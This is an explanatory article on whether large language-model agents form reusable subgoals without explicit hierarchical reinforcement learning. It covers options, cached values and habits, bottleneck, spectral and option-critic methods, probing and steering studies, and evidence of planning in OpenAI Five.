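# Whether Recurring Subgoals Arise in Frontier AI Agents Without Explicit Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning

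## What subgoals, subroutines and cached values are

A subgoal is an intermediate state or result that an agent brings about on the way to its task goal, as when a traveller finds their passport before leaving for the airport. Some subgoals recur because they are useful in many different tasks. Software agents built on large language models, for example, look for files, read documentation and obtain access to systems whether they are repairing a website or compiling a sales report. Hierarchical reinforcement learning gives an agent explicit mechanisms for finding such subgoals and storing ways to reach them, but most developers of large language-model agents are not known to use it. We can draw on reinforcement learning and the psychology of habit to ask whether recurring subgoals arise anyway, and in what form.

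### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. At each timestep *t* the agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state. It has to maximize the return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy from there on. In this framework, a subgoal's value comes entirely from the rewards that follow it. For example, holding the key to a locked room may earn no reward, but that state has a high value when there is a reward behind the door.

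### From language model to agent

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights so that the model assigns high probability to the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classes this as behaviour cloning, which means imitating recorded behaviour without any reward. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on worked examples and apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts. In early versions of this reinforcement learning, the model gave a single response to a prompt and received a score for it. In the agentic version, the model acts over many steps, observes only part of the state of the world, and produces both ordinary text and actions, such as searching the web or running a command.

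Zhang and colleagues define the reward for such an agent in three cases: a task reward on completion, possibly a smaller reward for progress at a given step, and zero otherwise. The progress reward matters for the origin of subgoals because a developer can use it to add one by hand. If a developer rewards the agent for each software test it passes on the way to a finished program, the agent can be expected to treat passing tests as a subgoal later.

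*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one such pipeline in detail. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek pretrained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, fine-tuned it on examples, applied reinforcement learning, and finished with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's evaluation of the outputs the model itself generates. Each training task consisted of a problem, an environment and a system for verifying the answer. The developers introduced no new algorithms at this stage and focused on producing tasks. The pipeline has no separate level that selects subgoals.

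The effects of imitation and reward are harder to separate than this sequence of training stages suggests. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining data included records of tool use, some of them from the developers' own reinforcement-learning runs. Under later reinforcement learning, the model trained more stably and reached a higher level than one without such data. A habit of searching before editing could therefore come from human text, from the recorded behaviour of an earlier agent or from reward, and the order of the training stages does not show which.

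The trained model still needs a harness, the software around it that turns its output into action. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is kept, when checks run and when work may stop. Some harnesses also divide the task. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that a harness for software engineering may maintain an explicit plan, or assign separate subagents to find the fault, repair it and verify the repair. An orderly series of subgoals could then come as much from the harness as from the model's weights. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

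### Options and flat agents

Hierarchical reinforcement learning typically represents a subroutine, or reusable stretch of behaviour, as an option. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines an option, such as "open the front door", as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩.

- The initiation rule I determines where the option may start: at the door, with the key in hand.
- The option's policy π selects the movements: insert the key, turn it, push.
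- The termination rule β gives the probability of stopping in each state: 1 once the door is open, and perhaps a small probability at every earlier step, so that the agent does not push for ever.

The open door is the subgoal. Many methods train the option's policy with a pseudo-reward, an internal reward for opening the door that is separate from the reward for the whole errand. A high-level policy chooses among the options. In the simplest arrangement, it selects "open the front door" and then selects another option when that one stops. Engineers can write the options themselves or use an option discovery algorithm to find them.

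A flat agent has no such upper level and chooses one basic action or token at a time. It may still make the same movements at the door, since Klissarov and colleagues point out that basic actions alone can always express an optimal policy. Options can reduce hundreds of small steps to a handful of decisions, which makes learning and planning easier, but they are less flexible. If the door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, a fixed door-opening skill may fail where an agent free to choose each movement would get through.

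A language model agent can name subgoals and still be flat in the sense used here. It may write "first find the configuration file" and then do so, but it produces that sentence token by token with the same policy that produces everything else. A single command can also start a long script, which makes one action large without adding a level that selects subgoals. Because flatness describes only how an agent chooses actions and how it was trained, a flat agent's weights may still contain an implicit subroutine, even though no engineer defined an option.

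### Stored behaviours, cached values and goals

An agent that reliably picks up keys may have a stored behaviour, a cached value or a goal that it holds for its own sake. Discussions of AI agents often fail to distinguish between these.

*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) illustrates the difference between planning, cached values and stored sequences with a driver who turns left on the way to work. A driver who plans afresh works out that the turn leads to Cedar Street and that Cedar Street is the fastest route. A driver with a cached value has learned that turning left at this junction is good, and no longer considers where the turn leads. A driver with a stored sequence makes one decision, to drive to work, and the turn follows automatically. Tying shoelaces works the same way. The person chooses to tie them, and the separate loops and pulls have no value of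 their own.

Cached values have a simple mathematical form. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, the agent stores a number Q for each action in each state and revises it after every experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, the maximum is the value of the best action in the next state, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose α is 0.5, picking up the key earns no reward, and the best action afterwards is worth 10. Over three updates, the stored value of picking up the key climbs from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. If someone then empties the room behind the door, the stored value stays at 8.75 until updates from experiencing the empty room propagate back to it. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes this tradeoff between cached values, which take little computation to use but are inflexible, and planning, which takes a lot of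 computation but adapts quickly.

An agent can store a behaviour without caching a value for it. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, argue that habits are sequences of actions that a goal-directed process selects as wholes. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, recall an older view that a stimulus can trigger a habit directly. On either account, an agent could fetch a key out of habit without any stored estimate of what keys are worth.

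Psychologists have used the two-step task to try to distinguish planning from the use of cached values. A player chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one, but in 20% of trials the screens are swapped. The player then makes a second choice, which may win a reward. Suppose a player goes left, gets the yellow screen because of a swap, and wins. A planner will now favour right, because it usually leads to yellow, whereas a player guided by cached values will repeat left. People do some of both. This seemed to show that people use cached values, but Dezfouli and Balleine objected that a player who carries out both choices as one fixed sequence would also repeat that sequence after a reward.

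Morris and Cushman replaced the all-or-nothing reward with scores from −5 to 5. In their simulations, this stopped stored sequences from producing the pattern that cached values predict. Their human players still showed that pattern, along with signs of stored sequences. The two mechanisms are thus separable, and people can use both together. The same distinction could be tested in language models, but this experiment provides no evidence about them.

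A cached value also does not imply a goal held for its own sake. *Putting desire on a budget*, a review of research on the brain chemical dopamine, notes that an animal cannot check a cached value against its present needs, but that the value still changes with new learning. An agent with a cached value for keys will keep collecting them for a while after they stop opening anything, then slowly give up. If it wanted keys for their own sake, new learning would have nothing to correct, because having keys would be part of what the agent was trying to maximize. Devaluation tests, which remove a subgoal's usefulness and check whether the agent still pursues it, can therefore mislead if they stop too early.

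Pseudo-rewards fall between these cases. While the door option runs, its policy pursues the open door as an end in itself, but the high-level policy may have chosen that option only because the errand required the door to be open.

### When storing a subgoal pays

Learning and storing a subgoal takes computation at the start but saves computation at each use. Economists call spreading an initial cost over later uses amortization. Suppose planning from scratch takes 50 units of computation per task, using a stored subgoal takes 10, and learning the subgoal takes 2,000. Each use saves 40 units, so the agent recovers the initial computation after 2,000 / 40 = 50 tasks.

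Stored subgoals also misfire, as when an agent fetches a key for a door that stands open. If misfires add an average of 10 units a task, the saving falls to 30 and the break-even point moves to about 67 tasks. In general:

tasks to break even = cost of learning / (cost of planning − cost of use − average cost of misfires)

If misfires average 40 units or more, storing the subgoal never produces a net saving. Whether storage is worthwhile also depends on how often the subgoal comes up, and these figures assume that it comes up in every task. If it comes up in one task out of twenty, and adds no overhead in the others, reaching the original 50 uses takes 1,000 tasks.

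Klissarov and colleagues treat the same issue as central to hierarchical reinforcement learning. Discovering a problem's structure can take more data and computation than solving the problem directly with a flat agent. The extra effort is worthwhile if the agent will face many tasks that share the structure, or if it can draw on existing knowledge, for instance from a pretrained language model. A widely used model reuses what it has learned on a vast number of tasks, so even fairly rare subgoals could be worth storing, provided that using them in the wrong situation does little harm.

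There is some evidence that people choose subgoals along these lines. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give the example of someone walking from work to the post office who first heads for a familiar café because the route from there is easier to plan. In their model, a plan's value is its reward minus the time spent computing it, and a set of subgoals is valued by averaging this over all the tasks the person might face in that environment. They tested 806 people on 30 small networks of connected points. The model fitted people's answers better than rival accounts of how an ideal agent would divide a task, but a simple rule of thumb fitted them best. It favours points that lie on many of the shortest routes, as a doorway does.

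The model leaves out the effort of learning the subgoals, so a subgoal can be worth using within a single task if it shortens the search enough. But a subgoal can also make the search longer. This happened when Correa and colleagues gave a midpoint subgoal to a planner that moved at random, because the planner would often have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint.

### Four tests for an implicit subgoal

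An engineer can point to an explicit option in the code, but a subgoal that exists only in a network's weights has to be inferred. Four tests, each more demanding than the last, help to grade how secure that inference is.

**Decoding** tests whether an observer can read the subgoal from the network's internal activity, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied probes to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Because a probe might be able to predict this from the position of the boxes alone, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board. The probes trained on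 the agent's activations did far better.

**Intervention.** The next requirement is that changing the representation changes the behaviour, because a network can carry information that it never uses. Bush and colleagues altered the plans represented inside their agent, which made it form and carry out different ones.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, found that a subgoal can be decoded even from layers where it is harder to control. They trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured places in a set order, both on a grid and in a simulation of a four-legged robot. The training data contained no rewards or subgoal labels. On the grid, probes could decode the current subgoal from the middle layers through to the last, but in both settings steering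 worked best near the middle.

A subgoal representation is **reused** if it serves several tasks. A network could instead hold a separate representation of "reach the red square" for every course that includes a red square, and each would pass the decoding and intervention tests. Kobayashi and colleagues trained one controller for each subgoal, a small linear adjustment to the network's activations, and used it wherever that subgoal appeared in a course. Because the controllers were trained, they could hold part of the skill. In the robot's case, they seem unlikely to hold most of it, since a simple linear adjustment could hardly contain the joint movements needed to walk around randomly placed walls.

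**Recombination.** The hardest requirement is that the agent combine its subgoals in new orders. When Kobayashi and colleagues activated their controllers in new orders, on courses longer than any in training, the networks completed the courses at a high rate without retraining. But the experimenters chose those orders. To let the system choose its own, they added a second network that learned to generate controllers and switch between them, then applied reinforcement learning at that upper level. This system succeeded on tasks with sparse rewards where ordinary token-by-token reinforcement learning failed. The flat network had learned parts that could be recombined, but in these experiments an explicit upper level recombined them.

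## The case for building subgoal discovery into the agent

Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning argue that an agent should have explicit machinery for finding subgoals, because learning a long task one small action at a time is slow. Klissarov and colleagues compare the choice to picking a programming language. A programmer with unlimited time and a single task might do best in assembly language, which gives precise control over the hardware. Most programmers use higher-level languages and libraries, because they can write a function once and call it from many programs. The resulting programs run more slowly, but most large software projects would be infeasible without these tools. An option corresponds to a function, and option discovery lets the agent write its own library.

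### What options are meant to improve

An agent that has never found a reward has to explore, and exploring by choosing basic actions at random is slow. In a long corridor, an agent that steps left or right at random needs 100 steps on average to get ten cells from its starting point. With an option for walking ten cells in one direction, it needs ten steps. Options can also take the agent to places from which it can explore further, as when a video game player picks up a key and can then enter new rooms.

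Once a reward arrives, the agent has to credit the earlier decisions that led to it. In the simplest form of Q-learning, value moves back one state each time the agent repeats a route. If the reward lies 100 steps after the agent picks up a key, the agent needs about 100 repetitions before picking up the key gains any value. If ten options of equal length cover the same route, about ten repetitions are enough. Flat agents can also speed this up by updating over several steps at once, so the advantage of options may be smaller in practice.

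Options can also transfer between tasks. An agent that can reliably reach a doorway can use that skill wherever the goal lies in the next room, because the doorway's usefulness depends on how the rooms connect. Options also shorten planning. A planner uses a model of the environment to predict the results of its actions, and each prediction can add some error. If the model predicts where a whole option will end, the planner covers the same distance with fewer predictions.

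Most discovery algorithms follow the same loop. The agent collects experience, picks an objective for each new option, trains the option's policy on that objective, and trains a high-level policy to choose among the options. A robot might pick "holding the object" as an objective, give itself a pseudo-reward whenever its gripper holds the object, and let the option start whenever the object is within reach. The algorithms differ mainly in how they pick the objective.

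### Bottleneck discovery

A bottleneck algorithm takes a record of the states the agent has visited and returns a list of states that many routes must pass through, with an option for reaching each one.

McGovern and Barto's method of 2001, which Klissarov and colleagues describe, compares successful attempts at a task with failed ones. It gives each state a score called diverse density:

DD(s) = (product of P(s) over all successes) × (product of 1 − P(s) over all failures)

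Here P(s) is the share of an attempt that the agent spent in state *s*. Suppose the agent has succeeded twice and failed once, and passed through five different states in each attempt. A doorway that appears in both successes but not in the failure scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.04. A state near the start that appears in all three attempts scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, and a state missing from either success scores 0. The algorithm turns states that score above a threshold into subgoals.

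The goal itself also scores 0.04 in this example, so the score does not distinguish a subgoal from the final goal. The method also needs some successful attempts, so it cannot help the agent reach the goal for the first time. Stolle and Precup later adapted it to a family of tasks by looking for states that the agent visits repeatedly while pursuing many different goals.

Betweenness does not need successes or failures. The algorithm draws a graph with a node for each state and a link wherever one action leads from one state to another. It then measures how often each state lies on the shortest paths between other states:

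b(v) = sum over all pairs (s, t) of w(s, t) × σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t)

In this formula, σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t*, and σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through *v*. The weight w(s, t) can be 1 for every pair.

Consider two rooms of four states each, joined by a doorway. Within a room, every state is adjacent to every other, and the doorway is adjacent to all eight. These eight states form 28 pairs. In 12 of the pairs both states are in the same room, so the agent can step directly from one to the other. In the remaining 16, the states are in different rooms, and the only shortest path takes two steps, through the doorway. The doorway therefore scores 16. Every other state scores 0, because no shortest path between two other states passes through it. (Counting each journey in both directions would double the doorway's score to 32, without changing the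 ranking.)

Şimşek and Barto weight each journey by the reward the agent can expect from it. Suppose a journey earns a reward of 1 if it ends in one particular state of the second room, and nothing otherwise. The doorway's score then falls to 4, because four journeys lead from the first room to that state. The doorway is still the only state with a score above 0.

The algorithm then creates an option for reaching the doorway. Typically, the option can start in any state, gives a pseudo-reward of 1 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere, and ends when the agent arrives.

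The main difficulty is scaling these methods. Most need an explicit graph of the environment, but a robot's camera may never record exactly the same image twice, so the agent would have no repeated states to connect. Some environments, such as an open field, have no obvious bottlenecks at all. Researchers also have few general results on how much reaching a bottleneck helps an agent earn reward.

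### Spectral methods

Spectral methods derive options from the overall shape of the graph. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) introduced the best-known ones, eigenoptions. The algorithm takes the graph and returns a series of pseudo-rewards, each with an option that maximizes it. It does not use the task's reward.

The calculation starts from a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

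L = D − A

The matrix A has a 1 for each pair of adjacent states and a 0 for every other pair, while D lists how many neighbours each state has. If we assign a number to every state, multiplying by L = D − A replaces each state's number with its number of neighbours times its own number, minus the sum of its neighbours' numbers. For some assignments, called eigenvectors, this multiplies every number by the same constant, the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, the numbers change little between neighbours, so the eigenvector reflects large features of the layout, such as separate rooms.

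In the two-room example, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 assigns the same number to every state, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The next smallest eigenvalue is 1, and its eigenvector assigns +1 to each state in the first room, −1 to each state in the second, and 0 to the doorway. We can check this for a state in the first room, whose neighbours are the three other states in the room and the doorway: 4 × 1 − (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1. For the doorway, the calculation is 8 × 0 − (4 − 4) = 0.

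The pseudo-reward for a move is the increase in this number:

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

An agent in the second room earns +1 for stepping into the doorway and another +1 for stepping into the first room. After that, it can only earn 0 by staying in the room or −1 by going back to the doorway, so the option stops. Reversing the signs of the rewards produces an option that goes from the first room to the second. Both options pass through the doorway, while the option based on betweenness stops there.

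Machado and colleagues saw something similar in a grid of four rooms, where the fifth eigenoption was the first to end at a doorway. They also tested whether stopping at doorways helps an agent explore by measuring diffusion time, the expected number of steps an agent acting at random takes to get between two randomly chosen states. Adding options that led only to doorways made diffusion time longer than it was with basic actions alone. An agent with these options kept moving between doorways and rarely chose enough basic actions in a row to reach the far corner of a room.

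The first few eigenoptions also slowed exploration, but adding more made it much faster than with basic actions alone, because some of the later ones cover shorter distances within rooms. A single long option can undo dozens of steps by a randomly exploring agent. A planner is less affected because it still considers every basic action, so a subgoal that helps planning can hinder exploration.

In large environments, researchers replace the explicit graph with a neural network trained to give similar outputs for observations that occur close together in time, while keeping the eigenvectors distinct. Many of these training methods assume that the agent can sample every part of the environment evenly, which a new agent cannot do. One solution is for the agent to explore, derive options from what it has seen, use them to explore further, and repeat. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended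 Exploration* (2023) reports that agents using such options maximized reward faster in environments with different layouts, even when the initial discovery phase was counted.

Someone still has to decide how many options to keep. Because the pseudo-reward ignores the task's reward, an eigenoption may also lead the agent through a region full of penalties.

### Option-critic

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) presents a method for learning options without separate subgoals. Given the number of options and the ordinary task reward, the method learns a policy and a termination rule for each option, along with a high-level policy that chooses among them. All of these parts start untrained and improve together.

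The method relies on two gradients, which show how to adjust a network's parameters to increase the return. The gradient for the option policies, with parameters θ, is:

Σ μ(s, o) Σ [∂π(a | s, o) / ∂θ] Q(s, o, a)

The first sum runs over states and options and the second over actions. The weight μ(s, o) reflects how often the agent is in state *s* while running option *o*, with later visits counting for less. Q(s, o, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* in that state under that option. Following the gradient makes actions with a high return more likely. Since the return includes rewards received after the option ends, each option is trained to improve performance on the whole task.

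The gradient for the termination rules, with parameters φ, is:

−Σ μ(s′, o) [∂β(s′, o) / ∂φ] A(s′, o), where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

*s*′ is the state the agent has just reached, and μ is the corresponding weight for that moment. Q(s′, o) is the value of continuing with the current option, and V(s′) is the expected value of choosing afresh. The difference, A, is the current option's advantage. If continuing is worth 8 and choosing afresh is worth 10, the advantage is −2, and the minus sign at the front of the formula means the update makes stopping more likely. If continuing were worth 12, the update would make the option last longer. Researchers still draw on this method. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), a paper on networks made up of specialized subnetworks, sets it out.

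Bacon and colleagues tested it in a grid of four rooms, where each move failed with probability 1/3. The goal stood in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, agents with options learned the original task about as fast as two kinds of flat agent, but recovered faster after the goal moved. Their options also tended to stop near doorways, although the researchers never told the agents that doorways were useful. This is some of the best evidence that reward alone can lead an agent to bottlenecks. However, the researchers supplied the separate options and termination rules, so the experiment does not show that a flat agent would form comparable subroutines.

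### Why learned options degenerate

When an agent trains options only to increase the return, they tend to disappear. Bacon and colleagues noticed that their options became shorter over time, and Klissarov and colleagues describe two ways this can end. Either every option lasts a single step, or one option runs for the whole episode, and in both cases the agent no longer has a working hierarchy. This happens because basic actions can already express the best policy, so the agent gains no return by keeping its options long or distinct.

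One remedy is to make switching harder. Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage in the termination gradient. If an option is worth 0.004 less than the average alternative, its adjusted advantage is +0.006, so the update extends the option instead of shortening it. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) develops this into a deliberation cost, a penalty on the agent for reconsidering its choice. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains the cost as the margin by which a new option must beat the current one to replace it.

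The deliberation cost makes sense because each decision uses some of an agent's limited computing power. But developers have to set the size of the cost for each environment, and researchers have not found a general solution.

Options can also fail because the agent learns their parts at the same time. Some algorithms estimate where an option is likely to succeed and only let it start there. If an option fails from some state early in training, the agent becomes less likely to try it from that state again, so it collects less of the experience needed to improve it. The region where the option may start can then keep shrinking. Bagaria and colleagues countered this in 2023 with a bonus for trying options in states where their policies are most likely to improve.

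### Pseudo-rewards that respect the task

Giving each option its own objective is another way to keep options distinct. The pseudo-reward in the betweenness example does this, but it takes no account of what the agent loses on the way to the doorway. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose an objective that does. In their method, the option collects the task's ordinary rewards as it runs, and when it stops, it receives the estimated value of the state it has reached plus a stopping bonus:

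stopping bonus = (w̄ − w) × x

Here *x* measures how strongly some feature is present, *w* is how much that feature currently adds to the estimated value, and w̄ is one of the largest amounts it has added. For example, the feature "standing in the doorway" has *x* = 1 in the doorway and *x* = 0 elsewhere. If standing there currently adds 0.2 to the estimated value but has at times added 1, the stopping bonus is 0.8.

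Sutton and colleagues first tested this on a two-room grid with 72 cells besides the goal. Reaching the goal gave a reward of +1, and each step into an area between the start and the doorway gave −1. The best route goes around that area, for a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. An option trained to reach the doorway by the shortest path goes through the penalized area, while the reward-respecting option, with w̄ set to 1, goes around it.

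The researchers then gave a planner accurate models of the basic actions and of one of the two options. The planner repeatedly updates its estimate of each state's value:

V(s) ← maximum over options o of [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)]

Here r(s, o) is the expected reward while the option runs, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that it ends in state *s*′, discounted by the time it takes. Basic actions count as options that last one step. An option is useful only if it gives the maximum in at least one state. The reward-respecting option made planning much faster than with basic actions alone. The shortest-path option made planning slower, possibly because the planner had to evaluate five choices in each state instead of four, and the extra one was rarely useful.

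The size of the bonus also matters, because an agent that values a subgoal too highly can behave in the way the method is meant to prevent. With w̄ at 100, reaching the doorway outweighed everything else, so the option went through the penalties, as the shortest-path option did. At 10, its behaviour was intermediate and planning was still fast. At 0.1, planning was fastest at first but slower later.

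This design stores the subgoal's value in the agent as a number that an engineer can read and change. The number records how valuable the doorway can be, and the agent prepares an option for reaching the doorway, but the planner still calculates whether to use that option in the current task. Sutton and colleagues recommend preparing such options only for features whose value changes over time. If the doorway's value never changed, the agent could learn it once and would not need to plan for it again.

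In a larger grid of four rooms with unreliable movement, Sutton and colleagues compared this method with the others. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic options. Planning with basic actions alone started slowly but ended slightly ahead of them all. That final lead may not mean much, because the scores were the planner's estimates and some exceeded the highest possible value.

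Option-critic's poor result is surprising, since its options also respect the task's reward. Sutton and colleagues found that these options had learned good behaviour only in the states the agent usually visited, and that some behaved almost randomly across most of the grid. The planner, however, updated states from all over the grid. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well option-critic performs when the agent acts without planning.

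Sutton and colleagues want an agent to choose subtasks, learn options for them, learn models of those options and plan with the models, all at the same time. They also propose that the agent construct its own features, in a design they call Oak ("Options And Knowledge"). In these experiments, however, they ran the steps one after another and supplied the doorway features themselves. They concede that researchers have rarely used options in deep learning, despite extensive theory. They blame this partly on the immense number of possible options and partly on discovery methods that don't account for how a planner will use the options.

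### Options that exclude the best policy

If an agent's high-level policy can choose only from a fixed set of options, the agent may be unable to behave optimally, as with the sticking door described earlier. Letting the policy also choose basic actions removes this restriction but gives the agent more choices to evaluate at each decision.

Committing to a subtask can cause losses even when the available subtasks are good. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that must finish each subtask it selects, even if a chance event makes another more valuable halfway through. They distinguish the loss that arises because the agent does not reconsider while it acts from the loss that arises because it was trained on the assumption that it could not.

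They illustrate this with a gridworld in which every step costs 1:

| | Agent finishes each subtask | Agent may switch at every step |
|---|---|---|
| High-level policy trained to finish subtasks | −12 | −11 |
| High-level policy trained to switch | −14 | −8 |

Letting the first policy switch subtasks before finishing them saves one step on average, and retraining it for switching saves three more. A policy trained to switch does worst of all when it has to finish each subtask, because its choices depend on being able to switch later.

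Liu and Jing prove that when a single high-level policy chooses among options, switching at every step is at least as good as any other switching rule, provided the policy was optimal for the rule it trained under. The guarantee can fail in deeper hierarchies, where a subtask may pursue a different reward from the task above it.

They propose that the agent commit to a subtask while exploring, when long stretches of consistent behaviour help it find new places, and be allowed to switch once it is using what it has learned. Switching recovers the losses from commitment within a given set of subtasks, but it cannot add a subtask that the set lacks. It also makes the finished agent more like a flat one, since the agent chooses again at every step, although it still chooses among subtasks.

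### The cost of discovery

The most serious objection is that discovering subgoals may not justify the training it requires. Bacon and colleagues point out that learning the policy for a subgoal can, in the worst case, take as much training as solving the entire task. An agent that learns ten such policies before it starts on the task could then use ten times as much training as a flat agent.

Finding the best set of options is also computationally hard. Klissarov and colleagues report a proof by Jinnai and colleagues that choosing a limited number of options to minimize planning time is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This holds even in small, fully known environments without randomness. Part of the difficulty is that an option's value depends on which others the agent already has, since a second shortcut between the same two places adds little. Efficient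 approximations exist, but some of their guarantees apply only to options that start and end in a single state. Hierarchical systems also take engineers time to set up, and many will prefer a simpler method unless the gain is large.

Defenders reply that an agent can recoup the effort of finding subgoals over many tasks, as in the amortization sum above. Some theory supports this. Solway and colleagues (2014) showed that the hierarchy that best accounts for a set of tasks, by a standard statistical measure, also minimizes the typical number of samples an agent needs to learn the best policy for one of them. Ivanov and colleagues (2025) search for options that reduce the average cost of getting from any state to any other, so that the same options can serve tasks with different starts and goals. Both approaches assume that future tasks will resemble the ones the designer had in mind, and options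 that suit one set of tasks can slow learning on another.

Existing data can also make subgoals easier to discover. Some algorithms divide recordings of behaviour into segments, label each segment with a code, and train a policy to reproduce the actions that go with each code. From recordings of a robot arm, such an algorithm might separate reaching, grasping and carrying without anyone marking where each begins and ends. These methods can also degenerate, for instance by using one code for everything. An algorithm called LOVE therefore penalizes codes that make the recordings take longer to describe, which favours long segments that recur. A language model can also propose subgoals or write the pseudo-rewards as code, so that the agent doesn't have to discover them through trial and error.

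These replies make a good case for explicit discovery in a long-lived agent whose surroundings stay much the same while its goals change, such as a warehouse robot. They are less decisive for large language models, because the resources spent on flat training can also serve many later uses. Explicit discovery would be worthwhile there only if it found reusable structure with fewer resources or more reliably than flat training does.

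## The case that flat training produces reusable subgoals

Flat training may produce reusable subgoals without any algorithm that searches for them. One main reason to expect this is that a network that learns many tasks needs fewer weights and less data if the tasks share computation. Another is that a network that predicts the behaviour of goal-directed people or agents will do better if it infers what they are currently trying to achieve.

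### Sharing computation between tasks

Suppose a network must learn 20 tasks of three steps each, all drawn from the same five steps, such as finding a file or logging in. Computing a step takes 1,000 weights, and connecting it to a task takes 50 more. Learning each task separately takes at least 20 × 3 × 1,000 = 60,000 weights. Learning each step once and reusing it takes 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 weights for the steps and 60 × 50 = 3,000 for the connections, or 8,000 in all. If the network has only 20,000 weights, it cannot learn all 20 tasks without sharing steps between them.

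Sharing also gives each step more training data. The five steps fill 60 places, so each appears in 12 tasks on average. Training on any of those tasks improves the shared version, whereas a separate copy improves only from training on its own task.

This argument could fail if the network is large enough to store a separate copy of a step for each task. It could also fail if two tasks need slightly different versions of the step, since a change that helps one may harm the other. The tasks may also share computation that has nothing to do with subgoals. For example, they might use the same weights to read an error message without sharing any representation of having fixed the error.

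### Inferring an actor's subgoal

The prediction argument applies to networks that learn by imitation. If *h* is the history of what an actor has seen and done, the probability of its next action *a* is:

p(a | h) = sum over subgoals g of p(g | h) × p(a | h, g)

For example, a person might be in a corridor with a red door at one end and a blue door at the other. People heading for the red door step towards it 90% of the time, while people heading for the blue door step towards the red one 20% of the time. If both subgoals are equally likely at first, the chance that the next step is towards the red door is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. After three steps towards the red door, the probability that the person is heading there rises to 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.2³), or about 0.99, and the chance of another step towards it rises to about 0.89. A network that tracks the likely subgoal can therefore predict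 the next step much better than one that always predicts 0.55.

When developers use such a network as an agent, it takes the actions it predicts, so a subgoal it has inferred can guide its own behaviour.

However, the network may learn an easier way to predict. In the corridor, the rule "repeat the last step" works almost as well as inferring the subgoal. Inference becomes more useful when the route bends around obstacles or the person changes direction after reaching a door, but it is useless if the actors in the training data have no consistent goals. Even a network that infers subgoals well might not be able to combine them in orders absent from its training data.

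### Signs of plans in OpenAI Five

Some of the earliest evidence from a large agent came from OpenAI Five, a system that surpassed professional players at the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to invade each other's base. Games last about 40 minutes and involve thousands of actions. OpenAI trained the system by having it play against current and past versions of itself. A separate flat recurrent network controlled each character on the team and carried a memory, called its hidden state, from one timestep to the next.

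Training used a discount factor of 1 − 1/6,300, so a reward 14 minutes away still counted for about 37% of its full value. But the algorithm passed gradients back through only 16 timesteps, or 2.1 seconds of play. It could therefore adjust what the network stored in memory based only on effects within those 2.1 seconds, and it relied on estimates of future value to account for everything later.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small networks to predict future events, such as the team destroying a tower, from the agent's hidden state. The training labels were close to 1 for imminent events and lower for more distant ones, falling to about 0.6 for an event 450 steps away, or about a minute of play. The networks could predict objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and they could make correct predictions further in advance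 when they used hidden states from later in the agent's training.

In one game against the world champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In another, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base but stopped predicting it when an enemy character came to defend the tower. Raiman and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent planned its objectives and reconsidered them as the game changed.

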